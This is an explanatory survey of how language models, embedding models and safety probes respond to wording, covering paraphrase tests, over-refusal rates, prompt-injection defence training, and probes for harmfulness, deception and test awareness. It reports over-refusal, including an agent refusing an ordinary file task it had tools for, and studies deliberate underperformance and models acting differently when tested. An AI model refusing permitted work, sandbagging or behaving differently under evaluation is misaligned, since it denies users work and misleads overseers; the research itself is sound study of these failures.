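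The paraphrases were often poor. In OLMo's version of the same sentence, the writer reread the poet's lines instead of his own comments on them. Llama-3-8b was the only model whose rewritten program still worked as intended. These are also single examples, so they don't show how often a model without its token heads preserves the meaning.

The evidence from translation is stronger. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They inserted them into a prompt that asked the model to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". The heads could not have been passing on the spelling, because the Spanish and Italian words share no characters with the Chinese one.

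A different group, called function vector heads, seems to represent the task, including the language of the answer. When the researchers moved the outputs of these heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model kept the word's meaning but answered in English. Moving outputs from the Spanish–Italian prompt to the Japanese–Chinese one, however, did not produce Italian. The two groups also overlap, since the top concept head in both Llama models was also the top function vector head.

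### How far hidden states follow shared words

A model can thus carry the meaning of a word separately from its spelling. But components that compare texts usually use the whole hidden state, where the two are mixed. Rizwan and colleagues measured how far shared words affect such comparisons. Their test uses an anchor sentence *a*, a paraphrase *p* and a lexical distractor *d*. A layer passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are the closest pair:

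*D*(*a*, *p*) < min{*D*(*a*, *d*), *D*(*p*, *d*)}.

*D* is the distance between two hidden states after scaling both to length 1. It gives the same ranking as cosine similarity, since *D*² = 2 − 2 × similarity.

One of their anchors is "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building." The paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the distractor repeats the anchor but changes "inside" to "outside". The distances below are invented to show how two layers might compare.

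| Pair | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor and paraphrase | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Anchor and distractor | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Paraphrase and distractor | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Result | fails | passes |

The middle layer fails because 0.50 is greater than 0.30. The late layer narrowly passes, since 0.40 is the smallest of its three distances. If the distances were unrelated to wording or meaning, a layer would pass about a third of the time.

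Rizwan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without instruction training, and two embedding models. They used incomplete statements of fact from CounterFact and image captions from SugarCrepe++. For the Llama and Gemma models, averaging the hidden states of all tokens generally gave better results than using the last token's state, most clearly on CounterFact.

With averaged states, success often dipped in the middle layers before recovering. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and even there the Llama and Gemma models often failed on SugarCrepe++. Instruction training made almost no difference in the first half of the model, but after that, success rose faster in the instruction-trained models.

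The weak region lay at about 40–60% of the model's depth. The same layers did poorly on several other tests of meaning, such as classifying texts and retrieving relevant documents, though not on grouping texts or reordering search results. Although these layers followed wording, probes for the input token were least accurate there. The states had become less useful for identifying words but not yet more useful for comparing meanings.

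Sentence structure might help explain this. The motorcycle distractor has the same grammar as its anchor, while the paraphrase rearranges the sentence. A layer that represented mainly grammar would fail the test even if it no longer encoded the exact words. Rizwan and colleagues mention earlier work linking middle layers to syntax, but their triplets don't separate shared words from shared structure. Paraphrases that keep the anchor's grammar but replace its words would help separate the two.

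### Why embedding models pass one test and struggle with the other

The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact. Their training partly explains this, but the test is also easy. In one triplet, the anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The distractor shares "originally from" with the anchor, but only the paraphrase shares the person's name, so a model could pass by comparing names without representing what the sentence says about the person.

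SugarCrepe++ removes most of that help. A distractor may change "open pizza boxes" to "closed pizza boxes", or have a child look at a spoon and hold a cupcake instead of the reverse. The embedding models did best when the distractor changed the main object in the caption and struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who does what to whom. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that training rewards the easiest distinction available, which is often a difference between names or objects. A greeting router or semantic cache built on such a model could therefore separate different subjects well but confuse opposite requests about the same subject.

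Rizwan and colleagues found related problems in two applications. In a test with 500 news articles, a language model wrote texts that reused an article's words but were supposed to convey none of its content. BERTScore, which rates a summary by comparing hidden states, scored these texts at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability a model assigns to a text, did so in 20%.

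The other application was editing facts stored in a model. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the most likely next token had changed for 56.6% of unrelated prompts worded like an edited one and 49.3% of unrelated prompts with different wording. Shared wording made these side effects more common, but most of them did not depend on it.

### Five wordings and three answers

The wording of a request can also affect which answer a model's components make more likely. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small language models to count a repeated word in a list that contained "apple" ten times, separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-3B gave three different answers across five versions of the instruction.

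| Main wording | Final answer | Leading number before layer 26 | Leading number after layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the number of times "apple" appears in this list | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| How many times does the word "apple" appear in the following list | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| How many times does "apple" appear? (after the list) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tally the occurrences of "apple" in this sequence | 10 | 8 | 8 |
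| Count "apple" in | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last two columns come from the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier hidden state to see which answer is ahead. With the original wording, 10 was ahead until layer 26 of 28, where the MLP block, which processes each token's state separately, put 14 ahead.

With the second wording, 10 was also ahead of 14 going into this block, but it stayed ahead. Venkatesh concludes that the leading number alone doesn't determine the outcome, and that the difference must arise earlier in the model. The block raised 14 relative to 10 with both wordings, by 1.75 with the original and 1.06 with the second. The rewording therefore seems to have changed the balance between the answers more than it switched a mechanism on or off.

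Changing the separator had a clearer effect. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words, Llama-3.2-3B answered 10, and the block pushed away from 14 instead of towards it. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 even with commas, but it counted correctly when the repeated item was the digit 1 or 0 instead of a word. Its error therefore also depended on the form of the list.

Venkatesh argues that the models had the right count internally but failed to use it. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states explained about 95% of the variation in the number of repeated words at layer 26. But the probe's training prompts differed only in how many times they repeated the word, and each repetition made the prompt one token longer, so the probe's predictions could have been based on prompt length. Before layer 26, 10 was the leading answer, but this is not clear evidence of a correct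 count either, since lists of 11 and 12 words also produced it.

Intervening on the block gives better evidence that it causes part of the error. When Venkatesh replaced its output with an average from prompts with ten different words, the answers for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 words became 8, 9, 11, 11 and 13. These answers follow the list length much more closely than a repeated 14 does, although those for 10 and 12 words were still too high by one.

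Besides their main wording, the five versions differ in how they ask for a bare number, and one puts the list first, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Venkatesh used one prompt per condition and always took the most likely token, so repeating the runs added no information about other prompts. Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters counted the ten words correctly with the original instruction. Newer models have superseded all five that Venkatesh tested.

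### Predicting the effect of an irrelevant detail

If a model's hidden states show that an incidental feature will affect its answer, a system could flag the question before the model answers. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tested this with physics problems. They wrote 155 sets of four prompts that differed in only one detail, and used a computer algebra program to check that the detail could not affect the correct answer.

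In one set of prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to calculate the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s. The prompts also include the area of the laboratory floor, which ranges from 10 to 80 square metres. The model correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it assigned to this answer was about 2.8 times higher with the smallest floor than with the largest.

The researchers measured the effect as the largest drop in log-probability from the first version *x*₁ to any other:

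*S* = max [log *p*(*y* | *x*₁) − log *p*(*y* | *x*ⱼ)], for *j* = 2, 3, 4,

where *y* is the correct answer. They called a set sensitive if *S* was at least 0.5, which means that the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. By this measure, Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 sets and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32. Only 25 sets were sensitive for both, so the effect isn't simply a property of certain problems.

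Some of the largest drops occurred when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In a torque problem whose correct answer was 6.928 newton metres, mentioning a separate wrench with a torque of 6.9 rather than 3.5 lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 10.03. However, Qwen got all four versions wrong, and the probability of the correct answer was below one in a billion billion even before the drop. A sensitive result can therefore mean a change between two negligible probabilities, which has little practical importance.

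Most of the changes altered a fact, such as the floor area, rather than only the wording. Fifteen sets came closest to paraphrase, giving the same quantity in different units, such as 200 W and 0.2 kW. Qwen was sensitive on all five of those used in the main analysis. But the difficulty also changed, because the prompts asked for the power in watts, so the model could copy the number from the first version but had to convert it in the second.

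### Whether the probe adds anything

Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen's hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict which sets would be sensitive. Its AUC was 0.760 at layer 18 of 28. A separately trained probe that used only one of the four prompts reached 0.747. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached 0.651, so the hidden states predicted sensitivity better than the words alone.

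The researchers also compared the probe with a simpler signal, the spread of probabilities the model assigns to the next token. A classifier trained on this signal scored 0.727, which was 0.033 below the probe (95% interval for the difference: −0.074 to 0.141). The probe may therefore be no better than a general measure of uncertainty. Another probe, trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly, scored 0.766 on the same sensitivity labels. Difficult problems and sensitive problems overlap, but the original probe still scored 0.738 after the researchers removed the part of its score that the correctness probe could explain.

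The probe may also have learned to recognise types of problem. On 15 new sets, an earlier-layer probe scored 0.820 overall, but only 0.667 on the sets with a distracting quantity and 0.688 on those with different units. Much of the overall score came from telling these two kinds apart. According to Mishra and colleagues, the probe recognises a problem's template well but is poor at detecting whether the distracting number is close to the answer. Some of its most confident false alarms were on problems that resembled sensitive ones but had no such number.

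Disabling four attention heads at layer 16 gave a clearer result, and one of those heads accounted for almost all of the effect. On 20 strongly sensitive sets, this more than removed the drop in confidence, so the model was usually more confident with the distracting value than without it. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, and disabling the heads hardly changed accuracy on 40 other sets. The heads therefore contribute to Qwen's behavior on the sensitive sets. Disabling them had much less effect on four of five sets with different units, and the same method had no reliable effect in two other models.

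### Adding named concepts to an existing model

Researchers can also build named concepts into the model's computation, as Routesplain does for a router. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, did this with a small existing sentence encoder. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose 100 concepts, such as "Economy" or "Nightlife", from Wikipedia's categories.
2. Run each concept's name or description through the model's early layers to obtain a vector for it.
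3. When a new text reaches the same layer, calculate how similar its hidden state is to each of the 100 vectors.
4. Build a new hidden state from those similarities alone and pass it to the remaining layers.

The new state loses some information because it has 100 numbers instead of 384. Bidusa and Markovitch therefore retrained the later layers to imitate the original model. Accuracy on three classification tasks stayed within about 0.4 percentage points of the original, and some versions were slightly better. The modified models gave the same answer as the original in about 93–99% of cases. When the researchers kept the classifier trained for the original model, accuracy on Yelp reviews fell by 1 to 3 points.

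These results show that the method reduces performance only slightly on those tasks, but they don't show that the answers depend on the named concepts. The model might do just as well with 100 unrelated vectors, and Bidusa and Markovitch report no such comparison. Their search favoured categories on which the texts varied most, so the list for Yelp includes "Potato museums" and "Veto" alongside more plausible concepts.

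A user can change a prediction by changing a concept's value. Bidusa and Markovitch reduced the influence of "Economy" in a model that classified reviews as positive or negative, and the model then classified some complaints about price as positive. One reviewer complained of paying 60 dollars for "a burger, fries, and water", and the excerpt doesn't contain the word "price" or "expensive". This suggests that the change affected more than a few obvious words. But the paper gives only three selected reviews and no count of how many reviews about other matters were also reclassified.

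Bidusa and Markovitch did not test rewordings. Their method uses hidden states, as do the distances that Rizwan and colleagues found unreliable, so a text could resemble "Economy" because of its vocabulary. If the reviewer reworded a price complaint and its "Economy" value fell, the user's adjustment would have less effect even though the complaint was the same.

### Training with named concepts from the start

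Steerling-8B, described in Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, had a concept layer throughout its initial training and can generate text. The company's software labelled the training data with over 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses a token, it divides its hidden state into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *e*.

Here *k* combines the named concepts, *u* combines a larger number of concepts that the model learned without names, and *e* is the remainder. The final step is linear, so the score of each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. A user can see how much a concept such as "shopping" contributed to a word, and can strengthen or weaken that concept without retraining the model.

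The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Because the amount of training also differs, that comparison can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. In smaller experiments with and without the layer, Guide Labs found that it reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale.

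The exact sum explains how an active concept affects the output, but not why the concept became active. The text's wording could still have activated it. Guide Labs acknowledges a related problem, where a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. Adjusting that variable would still change the output as predicted, but its label would be incomplete.

To check the automatic names, people rated how well names fitted lists of words typical of 34 concepts. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The ratings show that the names suit the words, but they would be just as high if a detector responded only to those words and not to the concept.

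Guide Labs tracks four properties of the concept layer as models grow: how accurately it predicts concepts, how well it separates named concepts from unnamed ones, how much of the output passes through concepts, and how well the concepts match their names. None of these measures compares a text with its paraphrase. For a greeting concept, such a comparison would show whether "nice to meet you" activates it as strongly as "hello", and whether a complaint about a Hello World program leaves it inactive.

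## Safety filters and probes that react to wording

"How do I kill a Python process?" is a routine programming question, but a system that responds to the word "kill" may refuse to answer it. Researchers call refusing harmless requests over-refusal. The refusal can come from the language model or from a separate filter, such as a classifier run on the message first or a probe on the model's hidden states.

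### Harmless requests that look harmful

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest, an early test for over-refusal, by hand and released it in 2023. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), it has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe requests and 200 unsafe prompts.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models on XSTest's safe prompts and several newer sets in August 2026. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each model refused. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed.

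| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

On XSTest, 0.4% is a single prompt, so the set can hardly distinguish these models any more. The models may have learned to judge such requests better, or their developers may have trained them on XSTest or similar prompts. The much higher rates on the two newer sets show that over-refusal persists.

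The table understates the problem for Opus 5 because it leaves out requests that the provider's classifier stopped. That classifier blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, almost three times as many as the model refused. Retraining only the model would therefore leave most of these false alarms. The other five models had far fewer such blocks, or none.

Measured refusal rates can also depend on wording. A common method counts a reply as a refusal if it opens with a stock refusal phrase. Across all 7,664 of Jordan's prompts, including harmful ones, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the method gave 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judges, because the model tended to phrase its refusals conversationally.

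### Changing one word

These rates don't show that particular words caused the refusals, since a model may have misjudged the request as a whole. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested the effect of single words on eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused, chose one word in each by its effect on the model's hidden states, and replaced it with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model.

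As a control, the researchers replaced an unimportant word in these prompts, which changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points, so chance can't explain the larger drops. But in the least affected model, a synonym made almost no difference, so single words are only part of the explanation. The researchers used only language models to check that the synonyms kept the meaning. A synonym can also make a request clearer. For example, "stop a Python process" is clearer than "kill a Python process" to someone who doesn't program.

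Zhang and colleagues also ranked 71,583 words by how far each one moved a model's hidden state towards refusal when added to the end of a prompt. The eight models' rankings differed considerably, but 60 words were in the top 1% for all of them. The researchers added ten highly ranked words to 20 harmless prompts that one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, almost never refused. These words raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it was doing more than matching words against a list.

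### Training against malicious instructions

An AI agent reads files, emails and web pages that may contain instructions from a stranger. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, usually on pairs of harmless and malicious examples. Words or formats typical of the malicious examples can then become shortcuts.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested three kinds of defence training on 97 ordinary agent tasks, such as office work and banking. StruQ teaches a model to follow instructions only in a marked part of its input. SecAlign and Meta's version of it, Meta SecAlign, train a model to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones. The tasks contained no real attacks, but the researchers added a phrase resembling one to each tool result with a probability of 30%. The agents had ten steps to finish each task. A separate test used harmless technical texts with phrases such as "override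 timeout settings".

| Model and defence | Valid first step | First step refused | First step malformed | Tasks finished | Technical texts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 63.9% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 85.6% | 0.2% |
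| Mistral 7B, none | 97.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% | 54.5% |
| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 36.1% |

Llama 3 with SecAlign refused a task at the first step, before it had read any outside text. It was asked to find a quarterly report in the documents folder and replied that it could not access files, although it had a tool for listing them. It gave the same kind of refusal on every retry until it ran out of steps.

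Li and Zhao attribute all these failures to shortcut learning. The technical texts are the most direct evidence, because the undefended models refused none of them, while the same models with StruQ or SecAlign refused between a quarter and 70%. Rewriting the texts without the alarming words would show whether those words caused the refusals.

The first-step failures are harder to explain this way, because the agent had not yet seen anything suspicious. SecAlign may have taught the models a very broad rule, such as refusing whenever a task involves tools. With StruQ, most first steps were malformed commands, which suggests the model had partly lost the ability to format commands correctly. That is a serious side effect of the training, but not necessarily a shortcut.

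The successful completions may also include tasks that an agent finished with a wrong result, because in every row the finished tasks and those that ran out of steps add up to 100%. Llama 3 with StruQ finished 80.4% of tasks despite its poor first steps, so most of those early failures did not stop it from finishing.

Meta SecAlign did almost no damage, which suggests such training need not make a model worse at ordinary tasks. But the task results compare it with undefended Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. Its 0.2% refusal rate also can't come from the 61 technical texts in the main test, because a single refusal there would be 1.6%.

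### Probes and word counts

A probe on the hidden states can draw on more than the words, since the model has already processed the request. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined whether probes for harmful requests use this extra information. They trained a classifier on the hidden state at the last token of each request to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets.

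The researchers compared them with naive Bayes, a classifier that knows only how often each word or short phrase occurs. With single words, its score for a text is

log [P(harmful) / P(ordinary)] + Σ *n*(*w*) log [P(*w* | harmful) / P(*w* | ordinary)],

where *n*(*w*) is the number of times the word *w* occurs in the text. A positive score means "harmful". The classifier ignores word order, so it gives "flights from New York to Florida" and the reverse route the same score. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets.

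A word-counting baseline measures how much of a test a system can pass without understanding sentences. If a classifier that only counts words scores 95%, a probe's score of 98% is weak evidence that the probe detects harm. But this doesn't mean the probe uses the same words, because two classifiers can reach similar scores with different cues.

To find out which cues the probes used, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with harmless content while keeping its grammar and length, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o reword the harmless versions to change their structure. The table gives the probes' accuracy on AdvBench requests. The correct answer is "harmful" in the first column and "harmless" in the other two.

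| Model | Original request | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Across four datasets, the probes classified only 8% to 37% of the same-structure rewrites as harmless. The rewrites no longer contained the harmful words, so the probes must have relied heavily on the form of the sentence. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes also react to alarming words, although many of those prompts may also share the form of a harmful request.

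The recovery in the last column is less informative. In another test, similar probes labelled most harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets as harmless. A reworded sentence might therefore get the right label only because it no longer resembles the harmful training examples.

When the researchers asked the same three models directly whether requests were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. Nobody had trained the models on those datasets for this task, so they could not have learned to separate the datasets by style as the probes had. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes do not use that understanding. Word cues already separate the original requests well, so also asking the models about the "bread" rewrites would have tested that conclusion more directly.

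How much hidden states improve on word counts depends on the property being detected. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested the detection of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. A classifier using weighted word counts reached an AUC between 0.84 and 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a larger gap, with 0.97 for a method using hidden states and 0.83 for word counts. Sentiment often depends on how words combine, as in "not bad".

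### Answer format and the choice of tokens

An experiment from September 2026 shows that a deception probe's results can also depend on which tokens' hidden states it averages. A researcher trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's hidden states for 287 honest and deceptive role-playing responses. The test had 912 responses to multiple-choice questions, some honest and some from a model that had deliberately answered badly. Each response appeared in its original form and as a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer.

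| Tokens averaged | AUC, original responses | AUC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

An AUC of 0.221 means that the probe usually gave honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones. Changing the format raised the AUC by 0.21 when the probe averaged over the whole response and lowered it by 0.19 when it averaged over only the last four tokens. The 95% interval for the difference between these two changes was 0.35 to 0.45, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A deception probe's reported AUC therefore means little without the format of the answers and the tokens the probe averaged over.

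The fixed sentence also removed the model's written reasoning, which may have contained the signs of deception, so the experiment doesn't isolate layout. It confirmed the effect on only one model. Knowing only which dataset a question came from was enough for an AUC of 0.946, so a high score could have come from recognising the source.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a method that could reduce such effects. The researchers insert "Yes." and "No." in turn as the model's reply and subtract one probe score from the other:

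*s* = score(context, "Yes.") − score(context, "No.").

Anything in the context that raises both scores equally cancels out, but a format that affects one reply more than the other would still change the result.

### Probes for "this is a test"

Safety tests are less informative if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers have therefore trained probes to check whether a model's hidden states distinguish tests from ordinary use. But benchmark questions often have a recognisable layout, such as four lettered options, and the probes can easily learn to detect this layout instead.

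*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) argued that its probe had learned something meaningful. The probe's AUC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length and 0.598 for one based on the number of special characters. These controls rule out two simple explanations, but the probe may have relied on other features of the prompts' layout.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used four kinds of prompt to separate layout from purpose: ordinary benchmark questions, ordinary user requests, user requests rewritten in a benchmark layout, and the opening lines of conversations from a dialogue benchmark. The first two are the usual contrast. The table gives the share of each kind that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled as a test.

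| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue-benchmark openings | User requests | User requests in benchmark layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

With the usual training data, the probe's output depended almost entirely on layout. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training sets, so length can't explain this. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic style without changing their layout had almost no effect on the output.

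Adding the other two kinds of prompt to the training data reduced false alarms from 94.5% to 7.2%. This shows that a probe doesn't have to rely on layout, but it is weaker evidence that the second probe detects tests. An opening line of dialogue may contain no sign that it comes from a benchmark, yet the probe labelled all such lines as tests. It may have learned to recognise that particular dataset. Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four sources, which can't rule this out. Prompts from a fifth source would be a better test.

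In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models themselves to identify tests. The best of 37 models reached an AUC of 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, the best AUC was 0.622, and some models that had done well on the transcripts fell to chance. Two of them labelled nearly every prompt in a benchmark layout as a test.

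Probes in the same study seemed much more robust. After training on questions from one dataset, they kept an AUC of at least 0.98 on reworded versions of other questions from that dataset, even when a model's own answers became much less accurate. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the hidden states represent the difference between tests and ordinary use regardless of format. But rewording a question may not remove every feature of its dataset. Devbunova's design is stricter because it gives ordinary requests the layout of a test.

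### Training data that helps probes generalise

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report better results in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes only on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical records and conversations with tool use.

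They tried to keep shortcuts out of the training data. When they just asked GPT-4o for examples, a few obvious words gave away the stakes. They therefore had it invent varied situations first, then write messages about each one in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They removed ambiguous examples, and used a word-count classifier to find and remove examples whose stakes were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

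The best probe design had an average AUC above 0.95 on the four datasets used to compare designs. It took a weighted average over all tokens, while probes that used only the last token consistently did poorly. Wang and colleagues had used the last token, so part of the failure they found could come from that choice, although they were detecting a different property.

GPT-4o labelled the training and test data, and the researchers removed unclear cases from both, so real conversations would probably be harder. Even on this test, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of the others. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would find 43 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain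 cases to a language model.

Machine-written training data can also create a shortcut. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on one to ten real spam messages plus others written by GPT-4o-mini. Adding enough generated messages to double the amount of spam improved the probes, but adding enough to multiply it by 10 or 20 made them worse. The researchers suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the generated messages. Only the spam was machine-written, so that style indicated that a message was spam. McKenzie and colleagues avoided this problem because GPT-4o wrote both their high-stakes and their low-stakes examples.

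Ordinary messages are much easier to collect than rare harmful ones. With ten or fewer real spam messages, using 1,750 ordinary emails instead of only as many as there were spam messages raised the best probes' AUC by 0.045 on average. On text messages from another dataset, the gain was only 0.012, and the probes found slightly less spam at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Another approach, from David and Fomin's *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), adds a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe then reads the hidden state at the end of the instruction. To test generalisation, David and Fomin left each of 13 datasets out of training in turn. They cite an earlier finding that the AUC of such classifiers is 8 to 16 points lower on this kind of test than on ordinary held-out data.

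The instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, which already scored well. Asking the model to classify the message as "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, helped the first two models almost as much, so most of their gain didn't come from the words "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself, since the request to classify may only make the datasets' harmful and harmless messages easier to separate.

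## Measuring and removing shortcuts that researchers planted

When a model fails on ordinary data, several features of the data often explain the failure equally well. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut. They add a cue to training examples, mostly those with a certain answer, and then test the trained model on items where the cue points to a wrong answer. Because they know both the true rule and the planted one, they can check which one the model followed on each item. They can also vary the cue's reliability and see how the model changes. But planted cues are often cruder than natural ones, so these experiments are better evidence of what a model can learn than of what it usually learns.

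### Words, styles and concepts as cues

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted seven kinds of cue in existing datasets. One dataset contains short messages labelled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement. For the simplest cue, a program added the word "honestly" to none of the neutral messages, a third of the amused ones, two thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones. An ordinary test set had the same pattern, and a second test set reversed it, with "honestly" in all the neutral messages and none of the excited ones.

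The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on each cue. The last two rows come from beer reviews, where the task was to predict the rating for palate, roughly how the beer feels in the mouth.

| Cue | Ordinary test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| Any of 15 similar phrases, such as "to be honest" | 91.0% | 50.2% |
| A sentence naming a country or a city | 91.5% | 33.7% |
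| Formal or casual style | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| The style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 73.7% | 18.7% |
| A passage about the beer's aroma or its appearance | 78.8% | 66.4% |
| A high or low opinion of the aroma | 91.2% | 69.5% |

The third row shows that a shortcut does not have to depend on particular words. The planted sentence was "I wrote this review in" followed by a place, which was more often a country for some emotions and a city for others. None of the places in the test sets had appeared in training, so BERT must have learned something close to the concept of a country, even though that concept had nothing to do with the emotion.

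In a more natural example using beer reviews, Zhou and colleagues joined each palate review to an aroma review with the same rating. A model could then predict the palate rating from whether the writer liked the smell. The model would have to understand the meaning of the aroma review to do this, but it would still be using a shortcut, because the concept it relies on merely accompanies the label.

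Larger models were not reliably better at resisting planted shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues trained three Llama models, all since superseded, on the same data and scored them by F1. When "honestly" was planted in restaurant and shop reviews, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 0.514 to 0.472 on the reversed test, while the larger Llama-2-13B's fell from 0.723 to 0.161. When the cue was the opinion of the aroma, the newer Llama-3-8B's score fell much more than that of either Llama-2 model.

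A method that selects the sentences relevant to the task almost removed the effect of the country and city sentence in the same reviews (0.505 against 0.501), presumably because it could leave that sentence out. The method did worse than BERT when the cue was an author's style, which runs through every sentence. Style was also the hardest cue to plant without changing the content. A language model rewrote the messages, and BERT scored lower on the ordinary test with the Shakespeare and Hemingway versions, which suggests that the rewriting removed some of the emotion.

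### Shortcut rate

A fall in accuracy shows that a model makes more mistakes, but the mistakes may not be the ones the cue would cause. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, therefore counted how often a model gave the cue's answer once the cue no longer matched the correct one:

shortcut rate = (test items where the model gives the cue's answer) / (all test items).

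Researchers trained small models, with about 10 million parameters, to work out nested arithmetic expressions step by step. Only the last digit of each result counts, so 81 becomes 1. One model could read all the working written so far. The other received a fresh context for each part of the problem, containing only the results that part depended on.

In one of six experiments, the expression had the form

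(*z*²)² + *y*,

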